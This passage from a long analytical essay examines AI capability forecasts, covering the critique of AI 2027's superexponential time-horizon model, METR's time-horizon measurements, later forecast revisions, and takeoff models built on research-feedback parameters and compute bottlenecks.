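H(t) = H0 × (1 − a·t/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a)).

The exponent is negative (−6.58 when a is 0.10), so the horizon grows without limit as the bracket shrinks to zero. It becomes infinite at t = T0/a, whatever the starting horizon or threshold. With a doubling time of 4.5 months and a of 0.10, this happens after 45 months, around the end of 2028. For 2030 the formula gives a complex number, which can't be the length of a task.

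The table shows how many months the curve takes to reach each forecaster's threshold from 15 minutes, without any research speed-up.

| Reduction per doubling (a) | Jurkovic's threshold, 250 hours | Lifland's threshold, 20,000 hours | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 45 months | 73 months | never |
| 0.05 | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 0.10 | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
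| 0.15 | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

The two forecasters' thresholds differed by a factor of 80. That difference moves the date by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by only eight months when *a* is 0.10. Changing *a* from 0.05 to 0.15 moves Lifland's date by 23 months. The original model sampled the doubling time from a wide distribution but fixed *a* at 0.10.

A Reddit user illustrated this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be useless, but the most common arrival date in the simulations was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035 because the two kinds of curve responded differently. The change adds about 36 doublings, which take more than 13 years on the plain exponential curve. On the plain superexponential curve, Jurkovic's date moves from 29 months away to 45, so what AI could do in 2025 hardly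 affected the forecast in that part of the model.

titotal accepts that a curve can be a useful approximation even if it breaks down later. In that case, there has to be some other reason to choose it. The AI Futures Project argued that longer tasks need few extra skills, so that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each of those steps is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the guess is at least consistent with the 10% figure. titotal doubted that it holds for language models, which have far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones.

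As a later, partial check, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and rose about evenly with each doubling elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Within the lengths METR has measured, these results don't support the idea that each doubling is easier than the last. They also imply that a horizon will seem to grow faster while it passes through the flat range, where the best models' 80% horizon was for much of 2025.

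The other arguments were weaker. METR had found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, but it had data from only a few models. It also warned that the faster pace could be a one-time gain from training AI to act as an agent. The forecasters also suggested that an AI better than humans at every length of task would have an infinite horizon, though they doubted this. METR measures an AI's absolute success rate, and even skilled people fail more often as tasks get longer, so an AI could outperform them at every length and still have a finite horizon.

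METR's data couldn't determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two curves to the data, each with three parameters, and they fit almost equally well. One was the superexponential curve with *a* = 8.4%, in which the time horizon becomes infinite before 2030. In the other, which titotal called "quadexp", the number of doublings is a quadratic function of time, and the horizon in 2030 is only a few months.

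### Errors in the code and the graph

The research speed-up also failed a backcast that titotal ran from 2025. The equation implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but in the same document Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. The forecasters had set the current factor at 1.1 to match that estimate, without noticing that the equation put the factor for earlier years well below 1. For the equation to fit both years, the final speed-up factor at the superhuman coder would have had to be only about 1.17.

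The "benchmarks" half of the preferred method had a different problem. The write-up showed a logistic curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which implied that AI would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027, but the code never used it. Instead, each forecaster entered a range by hand, August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland. The write-up did list these ranges, as titotal acknowledged in a correction, but readers could easily think the fitted curve had produced them.

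The fit depended on a guess about where AI scores would level off. The forecasters assumed a ceiling of 2.0, above the 1.5 they attributed to the best human, and reported that other ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. But every ceiling they tested was above the best human's score, and a ceiling of 1.4 would have meant that AI never matched it.

The most widely shared graph of AI 2027's forecast was not generated by the forecasting model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction in the time each successive doubling takes, though the model used 10%. The graph also left out METR's two earliest data points, which make the curve look worse when included. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, had plotted new AI models on versions of the graph and presented the match as weak evidence for the forecast. When titotal asked about the graph, Lifland confirmed that it was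 meant only to give a rough sense of the forecasting model. He then plotted the model's simulations that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the graph did not represent them.

Lifland replied to the critique within hours, on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, and offered titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. He conceded that the graph was misleading and that the write-up should have explained the hand-set RE-Bench dates and the hidden acceleration in the "exponential" case. He also withdrew an argument about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, which titotal had shown to point towards slower growth. He added that perhaps RE-Bench did not belong in the model.

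He held his position on the main disagreements. He argued that a model using only factors with good data would leave out some of the most important ones, so forecasters should estimate those by judgment. He admitted that the choice of superexponential function was "fairly arbitrary" but found titotal's alternative less plausible. In his view, the case for a superexponential curve is strongest at long horizons, since going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. Even assuming no built-in superexponential growth, he put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%.

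Lifland defended the model as the "least bad" one available. Publishing it showed where the team's estimates came from and gave other people something to criticise and improve. That justifies publishing the model but doesn't make its dates more reliable. Readers would give the forecast much more weight if they thought it extrapolated measured trends than if they knew the forecasters had chosen the decisive number by intuition. Lifland partly accepted this and said he might add a disclaimer, but he hesitated because he thought it could lead some readers to dismiss a model he considered informative. On the backcast, he said only that the team had not had time to look into it closely and that the speed-up seemed reasonable.

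### Six curves against METR's measurements

To show how little the data ruled out, titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted the data, offered a plausible explanation for the points each one missed, and endorsed none. There are now 20 more months of measurements. In the table, the crossing dates are titotal's. The last column is a reconstruction from the parameters and dates that titotal gave, with the 80% horizon starting at about 15 minutes in March 2025, or at titotal's fitted 9.5 minutes for quadexp.

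| Curve | Reaches 250 hours | Reaches 10 years | Implied 80% horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, 20% reduction per doubling | mid-2026 | mid-2026 | infinite |
| AI 2027 superexponential, with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 | between 250 hours and 10 years |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 | 13 to 25 hours |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 | 2.4 hours |
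| Exponential at METR's seven-month pace | 2031 | 2035 | 1.8 hours |
| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | never | never | 6 to 7 hours |

For the 2024–25 pace, METR's doubling time of 3.5 months gives 13 hours, while titotal's crossing dates imply about three months and give 25.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Those are 50% horizons, so they can't be added directly to the table. The 50% horizon was 50 minutes in March 2025, so it has grown 32-fold, doubling every four months on average. If the 80% horizon had grown at the same rate, it would now be about eight hours.

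It may well be shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's results for GPT-5, which put the 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon at 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. At that ratio, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about five hours. The gap may have widened since. In early 2026, commenters on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* noticed that the 50% horizon was growing faster than the 80% one, although the two had previously moved together. Some of them suspected noise in the latest 50% estimates.

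An 80% horizon of eight hours or less means that the AI 2027 superexponential curve was too high by a factor of at least 30, and that the one with a 20% reduction failed completely. METR's seven-month trend and quadexp were probably too low. The exponential curve at the 2024–25 pace has the right speed but is beginning to look somewhat high. The levelling-off curve comes closest to the horizon, but its doubling time would by now have lengthened to eight months or more. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is evidence against that, though weaker than it seems, because METR measured the 50% horizon and the curve describes the 80% horizon.

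This result does not refute superexponential growth in general. Without the research speed-up, the AI 2027 curve would have grown 48-fold in 20 months, doubling every 3.6 months on average. This matches the pace of METR's current trend and is hardly distinguishable from exponential growth with 3.5-month doublings, which gives a 52-fold increase. The two curves separate clearly only later, and by November 2027 the superexponential one would be six times as high. The speed-up caused the forecast's large error, and titotal's backcast had already shown in 2025 that this assumption was wrong.

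METR also changed its tasks during the test. In January 2026, it moved to a new task set, Time Horizon 1.1, which had more long tasks and dropped some flawed ones. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new figures fell within the old intervals. The November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The 50-minute figure from 2025 and the 27-hour figure from 2026 therefore come from different task sets, so the four-month doubling time between them is approximate.

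### What a time horizon measures

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the latest AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure. Its successor, released 2.5 months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that interval spans 13 months of progress.

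The jump led Ajeya Cotra to say that she had been much too cautious. In January 2026 she had forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Her method was very simple. She extended the past trend and raised the result a little because the pace might have increased. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March she already thought this forecast was too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median.

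METR's figures are more reliable for the pace of growth than for the time horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including those for tasks that no human had completed. In every variation, the doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If growth is exponential, that error would move the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could bias the estimated pace, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without data that METR has not released.

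A larger question is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to AI research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) lists the narrow range of tasks, all in software or research, as an important limitation. A program can check the answers to most of them, and such tasks are the easiest for companies to train AI on. The November update included work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

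*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's. If horizons on real work were growing as fast as METR's, a factor of 33 would delay the date they reach a given length by about a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October 2026. If that is right, the delay would be longer and still increasing.

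The AI Futures Project knew about many of these problems. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend, since nobody could say whether full automation of coding required an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and time. It would then be hard to tell steady growth from a curve heading towards infinity. He would have preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it, if anyone had measured it regularly.

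### Why the dates moved later, then earlier

| Published | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 (model) |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2029 to 2030 (model) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
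| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (all the forecasters) |

The rows are not strictly comparable because their milestones differ. An Automated Coder is somewhat less capable than the superhuman coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher is more capable than either, because a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI.

Lifland had revised the model in May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared. He treated the parameter *a* as uncertain, modelled the research speed-up in more detail, and let superexponential growth begin at a randomly chosen horizon instead of immediately. The medians moved to 2029 and 2030, though the model still gave a 25 to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

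In December 2025, the team replaced the April 2025 model with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. The new model uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, rather than extending the time horizon over calendar time. It then simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI labour produce that effective compute. With Lifland's median values, the April 2025 model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model put it in December 2031.

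The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference from the superexponential date:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mainly for the time horizon | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments, previously left out | about 1 year |

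The largest item is the research speed-up that had failed titotal's backcast. The team found that the old model had left out diminishing returns, meaning that improvements get harder to find, and had overestimated how much AI would help before it reached the superhuman level. A bug caused about half of that overestimate. Only 0.6 years of the total came from the 80% horizon growing more slowly than expected. Most of the delay therefore came from correcting errors that someone could have found in April 2025, and the team said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

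While the earlier model gave December 2028, Lifland kept his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he did not know about, and he later wrote that he was glad he had. This crude adjustment moved his estimate in the right direction if judged by the next model, but not if judged by his November 2026 forecast.

The new model was still very sensitive to the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delayed the predicted Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using the more recent four-month doubling time brought the exponential date forward to 2030. Thomas Kwa of METR reported in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, that the single parameter for whether doublings get easier could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought the time horizon was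 too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that parameter precisely.

His own model has eight parameters and does not use the time horizon. Let f be the share of research tasks that AI can do, L the amount of human labour and C the computing power. Research output is then

R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ,

where α and ζ (zeta) set how much labour and computing power contribute. Algorithmic efficiency S improves at the rate R × S^(1 − β), in which a higher β (beta) means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. As effective compute, C × S, increases, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

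When AI does 99% of the tasks, people can put all their effort into the remaining 1%, which then gets 100 times the labour. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so this raises research output only 2.6-fold. Most of the growth has to come from computing power and better algorithms. The median date for 99% automation is nonetheless 2032. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the inputs that made the most difference were β and how much effective compute it takes to automate more of the work. He thought both would have to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036.

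Kwa's model is more robust than the AI Futures Model, which it simplifies, but it doesn't provide independent support for it. Kwa took much of the structure from the AI Futures Model and based the parameters on educated guesses from other models and conversations, all in about 15 hours. The model also can't be tested well against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025. However, the simplification removes the parameter that could move a forecast date by 21 years, and it shows that a forecast of the early 2030s did not depend on a curve that goes to infinity.

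In April 2026, the forecast dates began to move earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to Time Horizon 1.1, added three new AI models and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, Lifland's from 5.5 months to 4.5. Most of the change came from measurements this time, but Kokotajlo also lowered his horizon requirement because one new AI model impressed him. The forecasters also checked the date against how fast AI was progressing compared with the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%.

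In August, the team added two alternatives to the time horizon, uplift and company revenue. Lifland and colleagues preferred uplift because its level at full automation is less uncertain. In its simplest form, the method assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides, grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)).

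Kokotajlo estimated that coders were working twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. Reaching it would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32-fold, the median in the full model, adds less than four months, so the threshold matters far less here than it did with the time horizon.

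The current level of uplift is now the weak point. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04, from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2, the same formula gives 44 months, which means a date in 2030. At the other extreme, the uplift reported in employee surveys at Anthropic had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies the extra speed was doubling every two months. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, though a constant bias would affect the growth rate less than the level.

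Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him about the same date. He had chosen the parameters without calculating the results, but he chose all of them himself, and the team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The agreement is some evidence that the date does not depend on one flawed measure, but much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be.

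The November 2026 update relied on another kind of evidence, METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived from this the 1.7-fold speed-up that had been so unlikely under their model. The update's five simple extrapolations, none of which used the time horizon, gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from 2027 to mid-2028. When the team kept only the AI Futures Model simulations that matched the new speed-up, the median date was February 2027.

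These dates depend on how accurate METR's estimate for one company is. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, measured on a logarithmic scale, an overall factor of 2 gives the team's figure of 1.7 from AI, while a factor of 1.3 gives only about 1.2.

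## Testing the feedback parameters: models of how fast takeoff would be

How much AI speeds up AI research affects both when AI can take over the research and what happens afterwards. Progress could keep accelerating, or it could slow down because improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Models of takeoff predict one or the other depending on a few parameters that describe how research effort turns into better software. Some published estimates of these parameters imply acceleration, and others imply slowdown.

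### Davidson's model

Much of the later work starts from a model that Tom Davidson built at Open Philanthropy by extending Cotra's framework. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, weighting the tasks by their economic value in 2020.

The basic method is to divide a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the more capable AI, and the speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run:

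effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson's best guess for the distance was four orders of magnitude. He expected effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year without help from AI, so crossing that distance would take eight years. His full model adds two kinds of feedback. Investment rises faster once AI can do about 6% of tasks and investors "wake up" to its potential, and AI does a growing share of the research into software and chips. Modelling human investment in more detail lengthened takeoff to about 12 years, and AI's help with research then cut it to about five. When Davidson sampled the parameters in 10,000 simulations, the median was three years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5. He expected superintelligence less than a year after the end of takeoff.

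| Input | Davidson's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative chip research | about 5 | Fitted to historical data |
| Doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative software research | about 1.25 | Fitted, using a rate of progress he chose by judgment |
| Training compute for AI that can do every task, with 2020 methods | 10³⁶ FLOP | Cotra's anchors |
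| Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | 4 orders of magnitude | Guess from weak evidence |
| Growth in chip research spending after investors wake up | 17% a year | Comparison with earlier booms, such as US defence and space research after 1945 |
| Most that unlimited AI could speed up chip research without more equipment | about 100-fold | "Wild guess" |

Davidson ranked the parameters by how much each one changed the length of takeoff. The training requirement came first and the gap second, and he had measured neither. The return to software research came fourth, and his figure for it was only partly based on measurement. Most studies of particular fields found that algorithmic efficiency doubled every one to two years, but Davidson followed Cotra in assuming 2.5 years for the most advanced AI.

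The evidence for the size of the gap was thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains suggests one or two orders of magnitude. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher, and Davidson extended that relationship, "heroically" in his words, to a brain ten times the size. He considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. At a steady half an order of magnitude a year, crossing the gap would take between two and 16 years.

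A critic who read the model's code found that one formula could give strange results. It uses the compute needed for all tasks and the size of the gap to calculate how much compute AI needs for every smaller share of tasks. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much compute as Davidson assumed, or 10³⁹ FLOP, but that 20% of tasks still need 10³². The formula then lowers the requirement for 5% of tasks from about 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵, a 12-fold drop, and investors in the model wake up about 2.5 years sooner. A new belief about the hardest tasks should not affect the requirements for the easy ones. When the critic rewrote the formula to keep the lower requirements fixed, the same change in belief gave a takeoff of 11 years instead of about 8.6.

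The critic's broader objection, which is harder to fix, is that whatever makes takeoff slow in the real world might also delay full automation. A shortage of good training data for harder tasks could do both. Davidson had concluded that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation comes earlier, because weaker AI arrives sooner and helps with the research. That is true in the model, where a user can widen the gap without changing anything else. The same problem affects any sensitivity analysis that changes one parameter at a time.

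### Crox's rerun

Kannegieter, another reviewer, gave Davidson five arguments for later dates. The data on inputs have since supported earlier dates. John Crox, who also graded Cotra's inputs, reran Davidson's model in 2025 with two changes.

| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's growth in computing power and algorithms | late 2034 |
| With a new guess of how much AI research AI can already do | 2032 |
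| With both changes | late 2028 |
| Average of three scenarios, two of them with slowdowns | about 2030 |

The 2040 date comes from the model's interactive version. The median of Davidson's own simulations was 2043.

Only one of Crox's two changes rests mainly on measurement. Epoch AI's data showed effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, while the original settings implied about 2.5-fold. The other change, which has the larger effect on its own, lowers the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³², a drop of nearly four orders of magnitude. Crox reached this figure by guessing that the best models of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, then adding most of Davidson's assumed gap to those models' estimated effective compute. Crox supported the guess with tests in which the models matched human researchers who had about four hours, but the tests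 didn't measure what percentage of research tasks the models could do.

Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. In Davidson's model, AI needs about six orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from performing 1% of tasks to performing 100%. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the share of tasks by the same factor, going from 1% to 10% takes three orders of magnitude, or almost three years if compute grows 12-fold a year. The choice within Crox's range therefore moves the date by less than three years, provided that Davidson's six orders of magnitude are right. Crox uses that figure without adding any evidence for it.

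Crox also left the return to software research at 1.25. To match Epoch AI's figure of threefold yearly progress in algorithms, he raised the growth of research effort to 2.4-fold a year. If effort had instead grown twofold a year, the same progress would imply a return of 1.6, and threefold growth would imply a return of 1.0. The return affects when full automation arrives and largely determines what happens afterward.

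### The software loop

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding good ideas rises fast enough, and a short calculation gives the threshold rate.

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and only software improves. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, so that

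software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research input)^r.

Each doubling of efficiency then requires cumulative input to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But after each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and the research gets done twice as fast. Dividing one by the other gives

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

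Each doubling is quicker than the last when r is above 1, and slower when r is below 1. The table shows how long ten doublings (a gain of about a thousandfold) take, in multiples of the first doubling time.

| r | Each doubling's length relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 17,900 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 |

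If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold gain takes about half a year at r = 1.2 and two years at r = 0.8. Both would be fast by historical standards, so takeoff could be fast even with r slightly below 1. Progress would then slow over time, but starting from whatever speed it had reached when AI took over the research.

Published estimates of r don't settle whether it is above 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed methods for estimating it in 2024. Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the survey found r could be above 1, but that its evidence was imperfect and differed from field to field. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compared the pace of software progress in several fields with growth in the number of researchers. It concluded that software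 probably improves faster than research effort grows, which puts r above 1. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, the extremes in the table.

The range is wide because r is a ratio of two growth rates, and nobody knows either one well. If both have been steady,

r = log(yearly growth in software efficiency) ÷ log(yearly growth in research effort).

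Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of both. They report that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress run from 1.5-fold to tenfold, partly because some cover only pretraining and others cover every stage of training. Combining them gives these values of r:

| Yearly progress in algorithms | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
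|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (pretraining, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5× (pretraining, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3× (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5× (all stages) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10× (all stages) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms and effort both triple each year, which makes r exactly 1. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers, which probably overstates r because researchers also had more chips to work with every year. For example, if staff double each year while computing power and algorithmic progress both triple, and staff and computing power contribute equally to effort, r is 1.2. Counting only the staff would give 1.6.

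Effort may now be growing faster than any of these figures. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left out compute used for internal AI coding because outsiders don't know how much companies spend on it. Including it would lower r unless software progress has sped up to match.

The calculation also assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research input, which isn't true while people still do part of the work. If a doubling of efficiency multiplies research input by only 2^m, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − m) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r × m is above 1.

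Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research productivity rises 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a rough value for m. Their estimate assumes that AI gave engineers no speed-up in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold speed-up by the time Anthropic's models scored 16 points higher. The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey, and they think it is very likely too high. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so m is about 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.6. With r = 1, each doubling would then take about a third longer than the last if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

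That is why Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. With the tenfold estimate and effort still tripling, r is 2.1 and r × m is about 1.2, which means acceleration. They acknowledged that they had almost no evidence on how research effort responds to AI capability, and they expected the response to strengthen as AI improves.

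*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects that m combines. Better software lets the same chips do more AI research, and it also lets AI take over tasks that previously only people could do. The paper treats research tasks as complements, so extra work on one can't make up for a shortage on another. While people still have to do some of the tasks, adding AI labour alone helps less and less, so the share of tasks left to people has to keep shrinking.

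The value of r may also change. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could cause a "growth spurt" by improving only part of the process. Suppose a training run has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. They expect AI to help most where a program can check the result with little computing power, as when making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model, where each test takes a lot. An r estimated from years of human research on all these problems could therefore be too high for AI that is good at only some of them.

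### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

AI researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. If labour can't replace experiments, a million AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might achieve little more than a thousand would.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu applied it to computing power and labour in AI research. They show that a software-only explosion is possible if σ and r are both above 1. When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that even a fixed team of humans would make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

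To estimate σ, they looked at how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If a company buys much more computing power per employee when the relative price falls, computing and labor are good substitutes. The data covered 27 company-years and gave an estimate of σ = 2.58.

They then changed one assumption. Testing an idea at a realistic scale takes more computing power as the largest models grow, so the input that matters may be the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which they measured as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

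To see how much this matters, suppose the labour and compute terms have equal weight in the production function, and AI increases the supply of labour a thousandfold while the number of chips or experiments stays the same.

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 (computing power and labour) | 330-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.89 (computing power and labour, different compute prices) | 16-fold |
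| 0 (frontier experiments and labour) | none |

The 0.89 comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks, in which they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe the checks' results as qualitatively similar to the main ones, but this one moves σ from well above 1 to below it, which reverses the theoretical conclusion. The reversal matters less in practice than it sounds, because the ceiling that σ = 0.89 puts on research effort is more than 300 times the starting level. A σ near zero would stop takeoff at the start.

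The data are too weak to choose between these values. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute at every company, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong would not affect σ, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

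The near-zero result is especially doubtful. Assuming that research compute is always one third of training compute makes the number of frontier experiments the same every year, so the data contain no variation in that number from which to estimate how companies trade experiments against staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate could be "badly wrong". They argue for taking it seriously because adding training compute to the regression changed the result, which should not have happened if the simpler version were correct.

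Because the statistics are inconclusive, the dispute is mainly about how research works. Those who doubt that chips would be a bottleneck argue that cleverer researchers can design better experiments, choose more carefully which to run and learn more from small ones. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, so a fixed number of chips would support more and more of them. They make the same argument about the months it takes to train each new model, a delay that the AI Futures Model also once left out.

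Whitfill and Wu's frontier version does not allow for that. Better algorithms make experiments more efficient, but they do the same for the largest training run, so the number of frontier-scale experiments stays the same. The result depends on whether researchers have to test ideas at the frontier or can keep working at a fixed scale as algorithms improve. The scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found supports the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues sketch an extreme case in which algorithms are useful only up to a limit set by training compute. In that case, capabilities would stop improving if the number of chips stopped growing, however good the algorithms became.

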